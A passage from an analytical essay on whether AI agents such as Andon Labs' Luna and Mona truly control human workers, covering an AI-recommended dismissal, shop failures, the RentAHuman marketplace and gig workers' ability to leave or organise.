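Andon Labs fired the employee after asking an AI for a recommendation and correcting its first answer. The company described this as the first time, as far as it knew, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but that overstates the AI's role. Although Luna had considerable control over hiring, Andon Labs kept the final say over dismissals. It is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, and Petersson said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

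Day-to-day control seems to have been weak too. An employee told Pirate Wires, in *The first human fired by AI* (2026), that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". But Luna can watch the staff through security cameras, and it revised the staff handbook after seeing someone use a phone during a quiet period, Moneywise reports. Its control was erratic, since it responded to the phone use but overlooked months of lateness.

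In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital accidentally tested how much the shop's employee depended on the AI when they tried to buy some mugs while Luna was offline. The employee could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it, and the sale took about two weeks of emails to complete. The employee lacked permission and equipment, which are closer to nutrients than to imported proteins. Similarly, the baristas at the café in Stockholm still knew how to make sandwiches, but had to take them off the menu when Mona failed to order bread in time.

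The café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in about a month, and the shop had not made a profit by August. Both were surviving on their owner's money at the time of these reports, which makes them poor candidates for the copyable firms that Rainey and Schönfeldt imagine.

These trials are good evidence that an agent can recruit and instruct people, but they do little to show that it can control them without human support. That may change, because Luna's and Mona's worst mistakes came largely from poor memory, which better systems could correct. The staff, however, were protected by Andon Labs' decisions about contracts and pay. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) noted that the company was opening up its platform, and other businesses that use such agents need not make the same decisions.

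AI agents can also hire people for single tasks through RentAHuman, a marketplace that advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The jobs include inspecting a shop front, collecting a package and holding up a sign on a busy corner, and the service holds the payment until the work is done. The number of profiles doesn't show how many people have been hired, and Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes the service's success as symbolic for now. The customer, whether a person or an agent, sets the budget, and people decide whether to apply. An agent that hires someone for an afternoon has little control over that person's training, income or future, so such hiring is weak evidence that people have become components, even on the staffing test.

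### Leaving, combining jobs and organising

People who can leave a system, or who earn most of their living elsewhere, are poor candidates for components of it. According to Bianet, some people train AI systems outside their full-time jobs. The shop employee who spoke to Pirate Wires worked at the shop part-time. Someone who takes one job from RentAHuman doesn't have to take another.

The same work can be a sideline for one person and the only income of another. Bianet's AI trainers also include graduates who face a very difficult job market and may have few alternatives, even though they have the same tasks and instructions as the other trainers. Individual accounts therefore can't settle the test of leaving, which requires counting how many people could find similar work.

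Counting a rider's employers would not be enough to measure independence either. In German food delivery, many riders work for subcontractors rather than for the platform whose orders they carry, so a rider who changes subcontractors may still get every order from the same app. Someone who works for two competing apps has more independence, provided that either one alone would pay enough to live on. Bronowicka and Kocher think banning subcontracting would help, and Germany's chamber of federal states has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

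App workers have also organised. Riders attended a European Trade Union Confederation meeting in Nicosia in September 2025. One said the work paid €8 to €10 an hour before tax and that the company would pay nothing after an accident. Delivery drivers in Italy have protested against their conditions. This is good evidence that workers can resist but weak evidence that they are free to leave, because workers who could move to a good job elsewhere have less reason to protest.
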